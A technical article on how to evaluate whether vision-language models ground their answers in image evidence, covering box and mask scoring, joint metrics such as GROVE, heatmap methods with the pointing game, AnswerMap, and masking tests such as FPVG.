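General-purpose models used to be worse at locating things in an image than models trained for it. *Point-It-Out* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 trailed Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL on scenes from kitchens, roads and robot workspaces. On computer screens, at least, general-purpose models now do better. When Sacco and colleagues tested models on 1,500 screenshots in October 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 83.2%, Claude Opus 5 on 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 77.7%, while the best of 39 specialist configurations managed 59.3%. Drawing boxes was still difficult. Fable 5 hit the right word 90.2% of the time but drew an acceptable box around a piece of text only 56.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 76.8% and 30.6%.

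Models score much lower in VQA, where they have to work out what the evidence is, than on these benchmarks, which all specify what to find. On Yu and colleagues' scientific pages, GPT-5.2 answered 81.4% of the questions correctly when given the right pages, but its boxes had a mean IoU of only 31.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 68.5% correctly, with a mean IoU of 15.9%. Among models not trained on the dataset, Qwen3.5-397B had the highest mean IoU, at 38.9%.

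Some of this is a difference of convention. The marked regions are complete units, such as a whole paragraph or a table with its title and notes, so a model that boxes only the table cell containing the answer would score close to zero. But the boxes were also less useful. Yu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.5-27B, answer the questions from crops alone. It got 77.0% right from the marked regions and 41.2% from the regions that GPT-5.2 had boxed. (A crop of one cell would also lose the column headings, so not all of those failures come from boxes in the wrong place.)

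### What else a region score measures

A model's score can depend heavily on how its coordinates are read. Sacco and colleagues asked for pixel positions on 1024 × 768 screenshots, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly replied on a scale from 0 to 1000, regardless of image size. A button at pixel (820, 600) is at about (801, 781) on that scale, and reading those numbers as pixels puts it below the bottom of the screen. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% with its replies read as pixels and 78.1% after the researchers converted them. Qwen3.8 Max's score rose from 2.8% to 55.4%.

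The score after converting the model's coordinates is the relevant one for a grounding test, although a misplaced click is a failure for an agent that clicks on things, whatever the reason. An evaluator can find each model's coordinate convention by asking it to box a few large, unmistakable objects in separate images, and should then apply one conversion to that model's whole test. Trying several conversions on each question and keeping the best would inflate the score.

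A second model may have drawn the region. Most general-purpose VLMs don't produce masks, so *VISTAQA* pairs them with SAM3, a segmentation model that takes a short text prompt and masks whatever matches it. If the VLM writes "the fielder's glove" and SAM3 masks both gloves, the VLM loses marks for SAM3's mistake. While building the benchmark, the VISTAQA researchers found that SAM3 often failed to isolate a specific object from a text prompt. They also used SAM3, with human correction, to make the reference masks for three of the six kinds of image, which may favour pipelines that include it. An evaluator can measure how much the segmenter lowers scores by giving it correct descriptions written by people and scoring the masks it returns. A VLM paired with that segmenter can't be expected to score much higher.

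It also matters whether the model gives its region before or after the answer. If $a$ is the answer and $b$ the set of boxes, a model that answers first produces them with probability

$$p(a \mid V, Q)\; p(b \mid V, Q, a)$$

and a model that gives its boxes first with probability

$$p(b \mid V, Q)\; p(a \mid V, Q, b).$$

When a model gives its answer before its boxes, the boxes may serve to justify an answer already chosen. When it gives the boxes first, the answer can draw on them, but the request has changed how the model answers, so its accuracy may differ from its accuracy in normal use. An evaluator who asks for boxes first should also run the questions without asking for boxes.

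In *Answer with Evidence*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions about roadside camera images, one to answer before drawing boxes and the other to draw boxes first. When a copy stated a number of objects, that number matched the number of boxes it drew 26.6% of the time if it answered first and 93.7% if it drew boxes first. Drawing boxes first also raised the F1 of the boxes from 52.2% to 73.0%, and the share of questions with both a correct answer and adequate boxes from 46.3% to 51.2%.

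Changing the order only in the prompt didn't work. When Guan and colleagues prompted the copy trained to answer first to give its boxes first instead, it produced more than 57,000 wrong boxes and about 6,100 right ones. So the evaluator should probably use the order a model was trained to use, if known, or test both orders on a small sample.

### Forms read correctly with boxes in the wrong place

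Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR+*, tested whether VLMs could extract information from urgent referral forms for suspected bowel cancer and show a clinician where each value came from. The forms were synthetic but included handwriting, crossings-out and missing entries. For every field, the model had to give the value and one box around the evidence. On 47 test forms, the results were:

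| Model | Value correct | Value correct, IoU at least 0.5 | Value correct, IoP at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 1.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.3% | 8.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4% | 6.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on 176 similar forms | 96.1% | 60.6% | 75.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 read the forms about as well as any model without special training. It gave a box for 81.9% of the fields, but almost none of the boxes were on the right evidence. Abioye and colleagues consider this worse than giving no boxes, because a clinician who followed them would look in the wrong place for nearly every field.

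That is true of the reported output, but it's less clear that the model couldn't locate the values. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, succeeded on 72.2% of Sacco and colleagues' screenshots, and its boxes on scientific pages scored poorly but well above zero. About 41% of Opus 4.6's boxes did touch some marked region on the form, though seldom the right one. A consistent error of scale would produce this pattern by shifting every box onto a neighbouring field. Abioye and colleagues did convert each model's boxes from its own coordinate convention. But the forms measured 1,654 × 2,339 pixels, and if the service shrank them before passing them to the model, a conversion that ignored this would misplace every box. Plotting the centres of the reported boxes against those of the marked ones would show whether there was a scale error, which would appear as a straight line with the wrong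 slope.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, by contrast, rises from 1.2% to 41.4% under the looser criterion, so many of its boxes were in the right place but the wrong size. Training mostly fixed this kind of error in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose strict score rose almost tenfold while its loose score doubled. Abioye and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the model where the boundaries of the evidence lie. A strict IoU score therefore partly measures whether the model draws boxes the way the annotators do.

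### Why two averages cannot replace a joint score

The last two columns of that table require the value and the box to be right on the same field. Many evaluations report only the separate averages. Like GPT-5.2's totals on the radiology questions, these leave the joint rate open. If a share $A$ of the answers and a share $R$ of the regions are right, the share $J$ of questions with both right can be anywhere in the range

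$$\max(0,\; A + R - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(A, R)$$

Two models can each get 80 of 100 answers and 60 of 100 regions right but have different joint rates. If the first model's 60 right regions all go with right answers, its joint rate is 60%, and three-quarters of its right answers come with the right region. If the second model finds the right region for all 20 questions it answers wrong, only 40 right regions are left for its 80 right answers. Its joint rate is then 40%, and half of its right answers come with the right region. If right answers and right regions were unrelated, the joint rate would be 48%.

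The range is as wide as the smallest of four shares: right answers, wrong answers, right regions and wrong regions. Here the smallest is the share of wrong answers, at 20%. The two averages therefore give a close estimate of the joint rate only when at least one of them is near 0% or 100%.

### GROVE, a joint score with partial credit

A count of questions with both parts right treats a near miss like a complete failure. *VISTAQA* proposes a graded alternative called GROVE. The benchmark has 1,157 questions, 314 of which ask about something that isn't in the image, so that the right response is to say so and mark nothing. The answer score $S_a$ is 1 or 0, as decided by another language model whose verdicts agreed well with people's. The mask score uses the matching rule given earlier, with two extra cases for questions that have no evidence to mark:

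$$S_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n_{\text{marked}} = 0 \text{ and } n_{\text{reported}} = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } n_{\text{marked}} = 0 \text{ and } n_{\text{reported}} > 0 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GROVE raises any score below a floor $\epsilon$ to that floor, takes the geometric mean of the two scores for each question, and averages over the $N$ questions:

$$\text{GROVE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\max(S_{a,i},\, \epsilon) \cdot \max(S_{m,i},\, \epsilon)}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

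The floor keeps a wrong answer from wiping out all credit for a good mask. These are the results for the five pipelines that combine a VLM with SAM3 and for VRT-RL, the best of the nine models built to produce their own regions, all multiplied by 100:

| Model | Right answers | Mask score | GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking with SAM3 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with SAM3 | 53.2 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
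| Qwen3-VL-32B with SAM3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with SAM3 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 with SAM3 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| VRT-RL | 36.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 |

Gemini 3 with SAM3 gave the most correct answers of the five pipelines but had the lowest GROVE score because of its mask score. It scored 92.0 on the questions with nothing to mark but only 13.8 on the other 843, so it probably returned no mask for many questions that needed one. Its answers identified the thing asked about as absent on only 41% of the questions where it was absent, so many of its correctly empty masks must have come with a wrong answer.

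Two hypothetical models show a weakness in the metric. One answers every question correctly but always marks the wrong region. It gets $\sqrt{1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.316$ on each question, for an overall score of 31.6, which is higher than VRT-RL or any of the other eight dedicated models. VISTAQA acknowledges the credit of 0.316 and calls it a meaningful penalty. The other model answers "that isn't in the picture" to every question and marks nothing. It gets full marks on the 314 questions where that answer is correct and 0.1 on the rest, for an overall score of 34.4.

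VISTAQA also gives each model's score with lower floors, so it is possible to see whether they help:

| | Floor 0.1 | Floor 0.05 | Floor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right answer, always the wrong region | 31.6 | 22.4 | 10.0 |
| Always "not in the picture", no region | 34.4 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| VRT-RL | 29.0 | 23.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 with SAM3 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 25.5 |

The 14 real models rank in the same order at all three floors, which VISTAQA takes as evidence that the choice of floor hardly matters. But it matters a lot for the model that always marks the wrong place, which scores just below VRT-RL with a floor of 0.05 and well below it with a floor of 0.01. Lowering the floor does not solve the problem of the model that denies everything, which overtakes Gemini 3 at 0.01. Reporting the two kinds of question separately, as VISTAQA also does, solves it, because denying everything earns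 the minimum score of 10 on the questions with evidence to mark.

GROVE is still useful for ranking models or tracking one during development. But a score of 45.5 doesn't mean that the model got both the answer and the region right on 45.5% of the questions, and the score can exceed both averages. An evaluator who wants to know how often both were right should report that percentage directly and state the threshold for a correct region, such as an IoU of 0.5.

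### Correct answers with the wrong layers

Teja and colleagues report such a share for Layered-VQA. They gave each model the whole scene along with every layer and asked it to cite the layers that supported its answer. On average, the 11 open-weight models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly, but they both answered correctly and cited exactly the right set of layers on only 9.0%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did both on 47.4% of the questions and answered 88.3% correctly. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 34.8% and 71.9%.

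An exact match is a strict requirement, because a model fails if it cites one extra layer or omits one required layer. The open-weight models cited exactly the right set 14.1% of the time, and cited all the required layers, with or without extras, 23.8% of the time. Accepting answers with extra layers would therefore raise their joint rate to 23.8% at most, which would close less than a third of the 50-point gap.

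For the stronger models, leaving out required layers is a bigger problem than citing unnecessary ones. On average, 97% of the layers that Gemini 3.7 Flash cited were required, but it cited only 77% of the required ones. In one scene, the question asks what object is to the right of a man taking a selfie and in front of a worker in a white helmet. The answer is a red bottle, and the required layers are the bottle, the man and the worker. A model that cites only the bottle includes the layer that shows the answer but omits the two needed to identify which object the question means. Under exact matching, that reply scores zero, the same as one that cites an irrelevant tree. It would be fairer to report the joint rate twice, once for the part of the image that shows the answer and once for everything needed to identify it.

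Some of the open-weight models' failures may be numbering errors. These models often cited layers that didn't exist, and Qwen3-VL-4B did so in about half its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash never did. The prompt told the models to use the number on each layer's label, not its position in the list. The labels start at 0 and the whole scene is also among the images, so a model that counted images from 1 would get every number wrong and sometimes cite a number higher than the last label. This would be the same kind of mistake as reading a 0–1000 scale as pixels, and an evaluator could check for it in the same way.

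Another of the experiments does without the models' own reports. Teja and colleagues revealed the layers one at a time over several turns, so they knew exactly when the evidence became available. Where the question was complete from the start and only the scene arrived in pieces, 39% of the open-weight models' correct answers came before the evidence did. Counting only the answers that came afterwards lowers accuracy from 42.0% to 27.0%. (For a wider set of conditions, the paper puts the share at nearly three in ten.)

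A model that answers before seeing the evidence can't have based its answer on that evidence. But the instructions pushed the models towards guessing, because every reply had to be either an answer or a request for one missing detail. A model that guessed "brown" early may also have checked the guess when the glove appeared and kept it because the glove confirmed it. The 39% is therefore better evidence of how often guessing can succeed on these questions than of what the models do when they see the whole picture at once.

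### A region that has nothing to do with the answer

A joint score shows that the answer and the region were both right. It doesn't show that the model got one from the other.

In Layered-VQA, answering correctly and citing the right layers seem to have been only loosely connected. Based on the published rates, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on 91% of the questions where it cited exactly the right layers and on 85% of the others. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 74% and 70%, and for the open-weight models about 64% and 58%. If the models had taken their answers from the layers they cited, one would expect their accuracy to fall more when they cited the wrong ones. Exact matching makes the comparison less clear, because it counts many partly right citations as wrong, but the difference is still small.

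Agreement between answer and region doesn't prove a connection either. Guan and colleagues replaced each number stated by the model that answered first with the number of boxes it had drawn. Agreement rose from 26.6% to 99.9%, but the share of questions with both parts right fell from 46.3% to 40.2%, because the numbers now repeated every mistake in the boxes. Rewarding a model for agreement alone could produce much the same result.

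A model that answers first writes "brown" before it begins the box. When SAM3 draws the mask, the region comes from a model that did not produce the answer. Asking for the region first lets the model use it to answer, but the model may still ignore it, so a model that takes the glove's colour from its prior can get a full score in either order.

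## Playing the pointing game on a model's heatmap

The evaluator computes a heatmap either from values inside the network or by altering the image and recording how the output changes, so the heatmap does not depend on what the model writes about its evidence. The pointing game then checks whether the hottest point falls inside the evidence region.

### Four ways to compute a heatmap

The evaluator first picks a number to explain, such as the model's score $y$ for the answer "brown". The simplest heatmap uses the gradient of $y$ at each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients, but the map is usually speckled.

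Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the gradients of a layer inside the network instead:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $(i, j)$ of the layer's grid, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k$ is therefore the average effect of feature $k$ on the score, and the heat $L_{ij}$ is high where features that favour "brown" are strong. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but an evaluator can apply it to a VLM by arranging the visual tokens in their grid and treating each entry of their vectors as a feature. Each feature has a single weight for the whole picture, so if the fielder's glove and the catcher's mitt produce the same features, they get the same heat, even if the answer depended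 on only one of them.

Raw attention needs no gradients. In every layer of the decoder, each of several attention heads assigns weights that determine how much the current token takes from each earlier one. The weights on the visual tokens, put back in their places in the image, make a map. However, a weight shows how much the model took from a position, not what it took or whether that affected the answer. The visual tokens have also mixed by then. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the mixing by multiplying the layers together:

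$$R = \tilde A_L\, \tilde A_{L-1} \cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

$A_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of its own vector that each token keeps. The row of $R$ for the answer is the heatmap.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treated the model as a black box. They hid random parts of the image thousands of times and recorded the score each time. A pixel's heat is the average score over the masks that left it visible:

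$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{f_1\, m_1(\lambda) + f_2\, m_2(\lambda) + \dots + f_N\, m_N(\lambda)}{N\, \bar m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $f_i$ is the score under mask $i$, $m_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ shows pixel $\lambda$ and 0 if it hides that pixel, and $\bar m$ is the average share of masks that show a pixel. To avoid speckle, Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7 × 7 grid, enlarged it with soft edges and shifted it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per map for one network and 8,000 for another, which is a lot of computation for a large VLM.

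### Token, layer and head

A classifier has one score per category, but a VLM writes a series of tokens, and each has its own map. If the model outputs "The fielder's glove is brown", the map for "glove" shows what supported naming the object, and the map for "brown" shows what supported the colour. With raw attention, the map for "brown" uses the weights at the position just before that word, where the model predicts it. The map can also change with the answer being explained. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked an early VQA model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant.

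Some methods produce nearly the same map whichever answer is being explained. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, gave nearly the same map for "zebra" as for "elephant". An evaluator can check for this by comparing the maps for "black" and "brown". If they are almost identical, the map shows what stands out in the picture rather than what favoured the answer.

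The choice of layer also matters. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes its own heatmap method, compared the attention maps from all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B with the point the model gave when asked to locate an object. By one measure, layer 15 agreed best and the last layer pointed the wrong way. A second measure was the chance that the map ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell. Layer 15 scored 0.38 on it, lower than the last layer's 0.46, and both were below the 0.50 expected from luck. The best layer of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.63.

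Only a few attention heads may track the relevant object, so averaging all the heads can hide its location. Finding those few heads requires a set of calibration images. When *AnswerMap* tried to pick them separately for each image, without calibration, the map's average position was about twice as far from the model's own point as the centre of the image was.

With so many settings, an evaluator could keep adjusting them until the heatmap points to the evidence. The evaluator should therefore choose the settings using a separate set of questions and keep them fixed during the test.

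### The rules of the game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare heatmap methods on image classifiers:

1. Take an image and a category of object that is in it, such as "dog".
2. Compute the heatmap for that category and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Find the highest point.
4. Count a hit if the point is on any labelled dog or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise.
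5. Calculate the accuracy for each category, then average over the categories.

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{Hits}}{\#\text{Hits} + \#\text{Misses}}$$

The 15-pixel margin was there because one method's maps were only 7 pixels along the shorter side, so their peaks could not be precise. The margin makes little difference for a large object, but it expands a 30 × 30 pixel box to 60 × 60, four times the area. Evaluators whose evidence regions are small should also report the result without the margin.

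Almost any heatmap will score a hit on a dog that fills the picture, so Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a difficult subset. It contains images where objects of the chosen category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

The pointing game does not account for the classifier's accuracy, because the heatmap method always receives the correct category, even if the classifier would have chosen another. For VQA, the evaluator replaces the category with an answer and the labelled object with the evidence region. If the model answers "black" and the map is for "brown", a hit tests an answer that the model did not give. A grounding test should use the model's own answer and record separately whether it was right.

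### A hit with most of the heat elsewhere

Suppose the map for "brown" has 16 cells, and each number is a percentage of the total heat. The fielder's glove fills the two cells in bold, and the catcher fills the four in the top right corner.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| **16** | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **6** | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The map scores a hit because its highest cell is on the glove. But the glove has only 22% of the heat, while the catcher has 42%. Moving 5 points to the catcher's 12-point cell from the catcher's other cells would turn the hit into a miss without changing either total.

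The energy-based version of the game measures the share of heat inside the region:

$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\, \in\, \text{region}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

The example scores 22%. Real maps can show the same pattern. *G-CAME* (2023) tested D-RISE, which *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced as a version of RISE for object detectors. The peak of D-RISE's map fell inside the correct box 86% of the time, but the box held only 18.4% of the heat.

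The energy score favors large regions, which collect a lot of heat from any map, so *Score-CAM* (2019) left out images in which the object covered more than half the area. The score also depends on a map's background level. Taking 2 off every cell in the example raises the glove's share from 22% to 26% without moving the peak. RISE averages probabilities, which seldom fall to zero, so even irrelevant pixels get some heat. This may be why it came last of eight methods in *Score-CAM*'s comparison, with 36.3% of its heat in the box against 48.1% for Grad-CAM, although it had done well in the original pointing game. The evaluator should treat every map's background the same way, for example by subtracting the map's minimum.

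Gu and colleagues used a stricter, all-or-nothing rule, under which the hottest pixels that together hold a given share of the heat must all lie inside the box. In the example, it takes five cells to reach half the heat, and four of them are on the catcher, outside the box, so the map fails. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) describes a softer rule that counts each hot pixel as a hit or a miss, which would give this map one in five. Under that rule, a random map should score about the box's share of the image, but the paper's random maps scored almost zero, so its published scores may come from the all-or-nothing rule.

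### Maps for things that are not there

Every map has a highest point, even if the model found nothing. The original game doesn't test whether a map can show that an object is absent, because it only uses objects that are present. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore computed maps for a classifier's five most likely categories and rejected a category if its map's peak was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent category counted as a hit. They describe this as adding recall to a game that measured only precision. On this version, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and Zhang and colleagues' best method scored 60.30%.

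This version needs a baseline that rejects every category. If two of the five categories are in the picture, that baseline scores 60% without locating anything. Reporting present and absent categories separately is safer, as with VISTAQA's questions about missing objects.

### GQA's grounding score

*GQA* (2019), a large VQA benchmark, measures how much of a model's visual attention falls on the region that the question or answer refers to. This is an energy score for attention:

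$$\text{grounding} = \sum_{j\, \in\, \text{region}} a_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

where $a_j$ is the attention on part $j$ of the image. Two models of the time scored 78 and 82 out of 100. When the researchers gave the model a plain grid instead of objects found by a detector, the score fell to 43. They conclude that objects let a model focus more precisely. But a detector rarely proposes an empty patch of grass, so attention spread evenly over its boxes would probably also score higher than attention spread evenly over a grid. *GQA* gives no score for even attention, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 78 or 82 the models earned.

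In a current VLM, text tokens also receive attention, so the evaluator has to rescale the weights on the visual tokens to add up to 1. A model that gives the image 1% of its attention can then get the same score as one that gives it 50%, so the evaluator should report the image's original share of attention beside the score.

### Baselines for position and size

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues measured how far this alone would go by always pointing at the centre of the image. They used two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, and three networks:

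| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| LRP on CNN-S | 68.1% | 41.3% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Gradients on GoogleNet | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop on GoogleNet | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

On VOC, LRP scored 68.1%, which is lower than the first-row baseline that ignores the image. Without that baseline, LRP's score would look respectable, and better than the 53.8% that the strongest method scored on COCO.

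Centre bias is still a problem with newer data. In *AnswerMap*'s tests, the image's centre fell on the target in 40.5% of images in RefCOCOg, a set of described objects, and 58.1% of those in CAVE, a set of odd details in scenes. Attention from Qwen3-VL-4B's best layer scored 40.0% and 57.2%. The researchers probably used the attention map's average position. If so, the comparison is a little unfair to attention, because the average of any spread-out map lies near the middle, and using the map's peak might have given a higher or lower score.

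A random-box baseline accounts for the size of the evidence region. The evaluator places a box of the same size at random in the image and checks whether the map's peak falls inside it. Repeating this many times gives the hit rate expected by chance for a region of that size.

A shifted-box baseline controls for size and position together. It keeps the map and moves the evidence box by a fixed rule, for instance by mirroring it left to right, so that the new box has the same size and is just as far from the centre. A map that merely favours the middle will hit both boxes equally often. In the worked example, the mirrored box covers the bottom two cells of the right-hand column and holds 7% of the heat, so the glove's 22% is not just an effect of where it is. (If the evidence is in the middle of the picture, the two boxes overlap and the evaluator needs a different shift.)

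An even harder test is to move the box to a likely distractor, here the catcher. The catcher's four cells hold more heat in total than the glove's two, and almost as much per cell (10.5% against 11%), so the heatmap barely distinguishes the two players. An evaluator who reported only the hit would miss this.

### AnswerMap's strips

AnswerMap builds its map from the model's answers about parts of the image. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows each strip to the model by itself, and asks whether the thing in the query is present. From the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, it calculates the probability of "yes" for each strip. The heat in a cell is the product for the row $i$ and column $j$ that cross there:

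$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p^{\text{row}}_i \times p^{\text{col}}_j$$

This method takes 16 queries for an 8 × 8 map, compared with 65 for masking each cell in turn and thousands for RISE. It also doesn't require choosing layers and heads, and it works on closed models, provided their first-token probabilities are available. The researchers ran it on GPT-6 Sol through its public interface.

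AnswerMap agreed with Qwen3-VL-4B's own pointing much better than attention did, scoring 0.82 against 0.38 for attention's best layer. The researchers also took correctly answered questions about text in photographs and greyed out the hottest eighth of each image. This changed 53% of the answers, compared with 49% for maps made by masking one cell at a time, 19% for attention and 8% for random cells. On three other models, however, AnswerMap beat cell-by-cell masking by less than one percentage point on this test, so its main advantage over masking is that it takes less computation.

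An AnswerMap can also locate objects for a model that is bad at writing coordinates. The medical model Lingshu-7B gave unreadable replies to 30% of the RefCOCOg queries. Its own points were correct 46.7% of the time, while the average position of its AnswerMap was correct 57.7% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-4B, which points well, the map was much less accurate than the model's own points (67.5% against 94.5%).

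The strips can mislead when an image contains two similar objects. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the two rows and two columns that contain the fielder's glove and the catcher's mitt. All four crossings then get a heat of 0.81, including the two that contain neither. *AnswerMap* acknowledges these false peaks. A narrow strip may also cut off the fielder's body, leaving nothing to show whose glove it is.

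A more basic limit is that asking whether a strip contains the fielder's glove is different from asking what colour the glove is. *AnswerMap* says that its map depends on the image by construction, and a blank picture did produce a flat map. But this doesn't show that the model's earlier answer depended on the image, and that answer may still have come from its prior.

### What a hit shows about the cause

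A hit rate well above the baselines shows that the map carries information about where the evidence is. If the map is a good map of the model's own answer, the hit rate also gives some reason to think that the model distinguished the evidence from the rest of the scene. The hit rate does not establish that the evidence caused the answer.

The pointing game measures whether a heatmap is plausible to a person, not whether it is faithful to the model. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a car on a road. If a classifier labels the photo "car" because of the road, an accurate map will highlight the road and score a miss, while a map that highlights the car will score a hit despite being wrong about the model.

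How well a heatmap shows which parts of the image caused the model's output is a separate question. In an early test, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the changes in a classifier's score when they hid patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was better than three rival methods but still weak. However, hiding a patch is itself an imperfect way to measure that patch's effect.

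The strength of the heatmap's peak doesn't reliably show whether a correct answer depends on the image either. *AnswerMap* recorded which correct answers stayed the same when the whole image was removed, then tested whether the map's maximum value could distinguish them from the answers that changed. The maximum did no better than chance (0.49, where chance is 0.50).

Heatmaps also don't show what information the model took from the area they highlight. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that heatmaps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones, and he explores this limitation as one explanation. In the baseball photograph, a model might use the fielder's glove only to confirm that there is a glove, and then answer "brown" because most gloves are. The peak would be in the right place, but the model would still answer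 "brown" if the glove were black.

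## Masking the evidence and watching the answer

Masking tests more directly than a heatmap whether an answer depends on the evidence. A full test has three runs:

1. The model answers with the whole image.
2. The model answers with only the evidence visible.
3. The model answers with the evidence hidden and everything else visible.

If the answer rests on the evidence, it should stay the same in the second run and change in the third. (For the glove question, the second run should also show the fielder.)

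### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for language models in 2020 that use the probability of the answer. Reich and colleagues write them for VQA as

$$\text{suff} = p(\hat a \mid \text{all}) - p(\hat a \mid \text{relevant}), \qquad \text{comp} = p(\hat a \mid \text{all}) - p(\hat a \mid \text{irrelevant})$$

$\hat a$ is the answer the model gives when it is given the whole image, whether or not that answer is correct. Sufficiency is how much the probability of $\hat a$ drops when the model is given only the evidence, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is how much it drops when the model is given everything except the evidence, so a high value is good.

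Suppose two models both answer "brown" with a probability of 0.90:

| | Whole image | Evidence only | Evidence hidden | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the glove | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Model that relies on its prior | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The second model has the better sufficiency score because it ignores the image, so masking most of the image barely changes its answers. Only the comprehensiveness score reveals this.

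Reich and colleagues object that evaluators average each of these measures over the whole dataset, which doesn't show whether a model did well on both for the same question. They examined UpDn, an attention-based VQA model from 2018, and found many questions where the answer's probability fell by less than 1 point with only the evidence visible. For many of those questions, it also fell by less than 20 points with the evidence hidden.

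The other objection is that the probability of one answer doesn't show whether the model changed its answer. If "brown" falls from 0.40 to 0.39 while "black" rises from 0.35 to 0.45, the sufficiency score is very good, at 0.01, but the model now answers "black". "Brown" can also fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and still be the model's answer.

### FPVG

Reich and colleagues' own measure, Faithful & Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), compares the answers themselves and requires both behaviours on the same question:

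$$\text{FPVG}_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a_{\text{all}} = \hat a_{\text{relevant}} \text{ and } \hat a_{\text{all}} \neq \hat a_{\text{irrelevant}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model's score is the share of questions $j$ with a value of 1. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that relies on the right glove but gets its colour wrong can still get a 1 for that question.

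The models they tested receive one vector for each object that a detector finds in the image, rather than a grid of patches. The evaluator hides an object by leaving out its vector, without painting over any of the image. A detected box counts as relevant if its IoU with an annotated object is above 0.5, and it can't count as irrelevant if it covers more than a quarter of one. With one of the two detectors, an average image had 91 objects, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant. The other 24 or so appeared only in the run with the whole image.

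On the GQA benchmark, nine models scored between 22.6% and 36.2%. Most of the failures occurred in the third run, where the model saw only the irrelevant objects. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDn kept its answer on 77.6% of the questions when it saw only the relevant objects. It met both conditions, also changing its answer when it saw only the irrelevant objects, on only 17.5% of the questions. So on roughly three-quarters of the questions where it met the first condition, UpDn gave the same answer from the irrelevant objects.

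Some of those failures probably don't reflect bad grounding. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question once the evidence is hidden, it will repeat its earlier answer half the time, and FPVG counts every repeat as a failure. The annotations can also be incomplete. Reich and colleagues cite a question about a footballer's jersey where the label covers only one player, although his teammates wear the same colours. The glove question has the same problem, because hiding the fielder's brown glove leaves the catcher's brown mitt in view.

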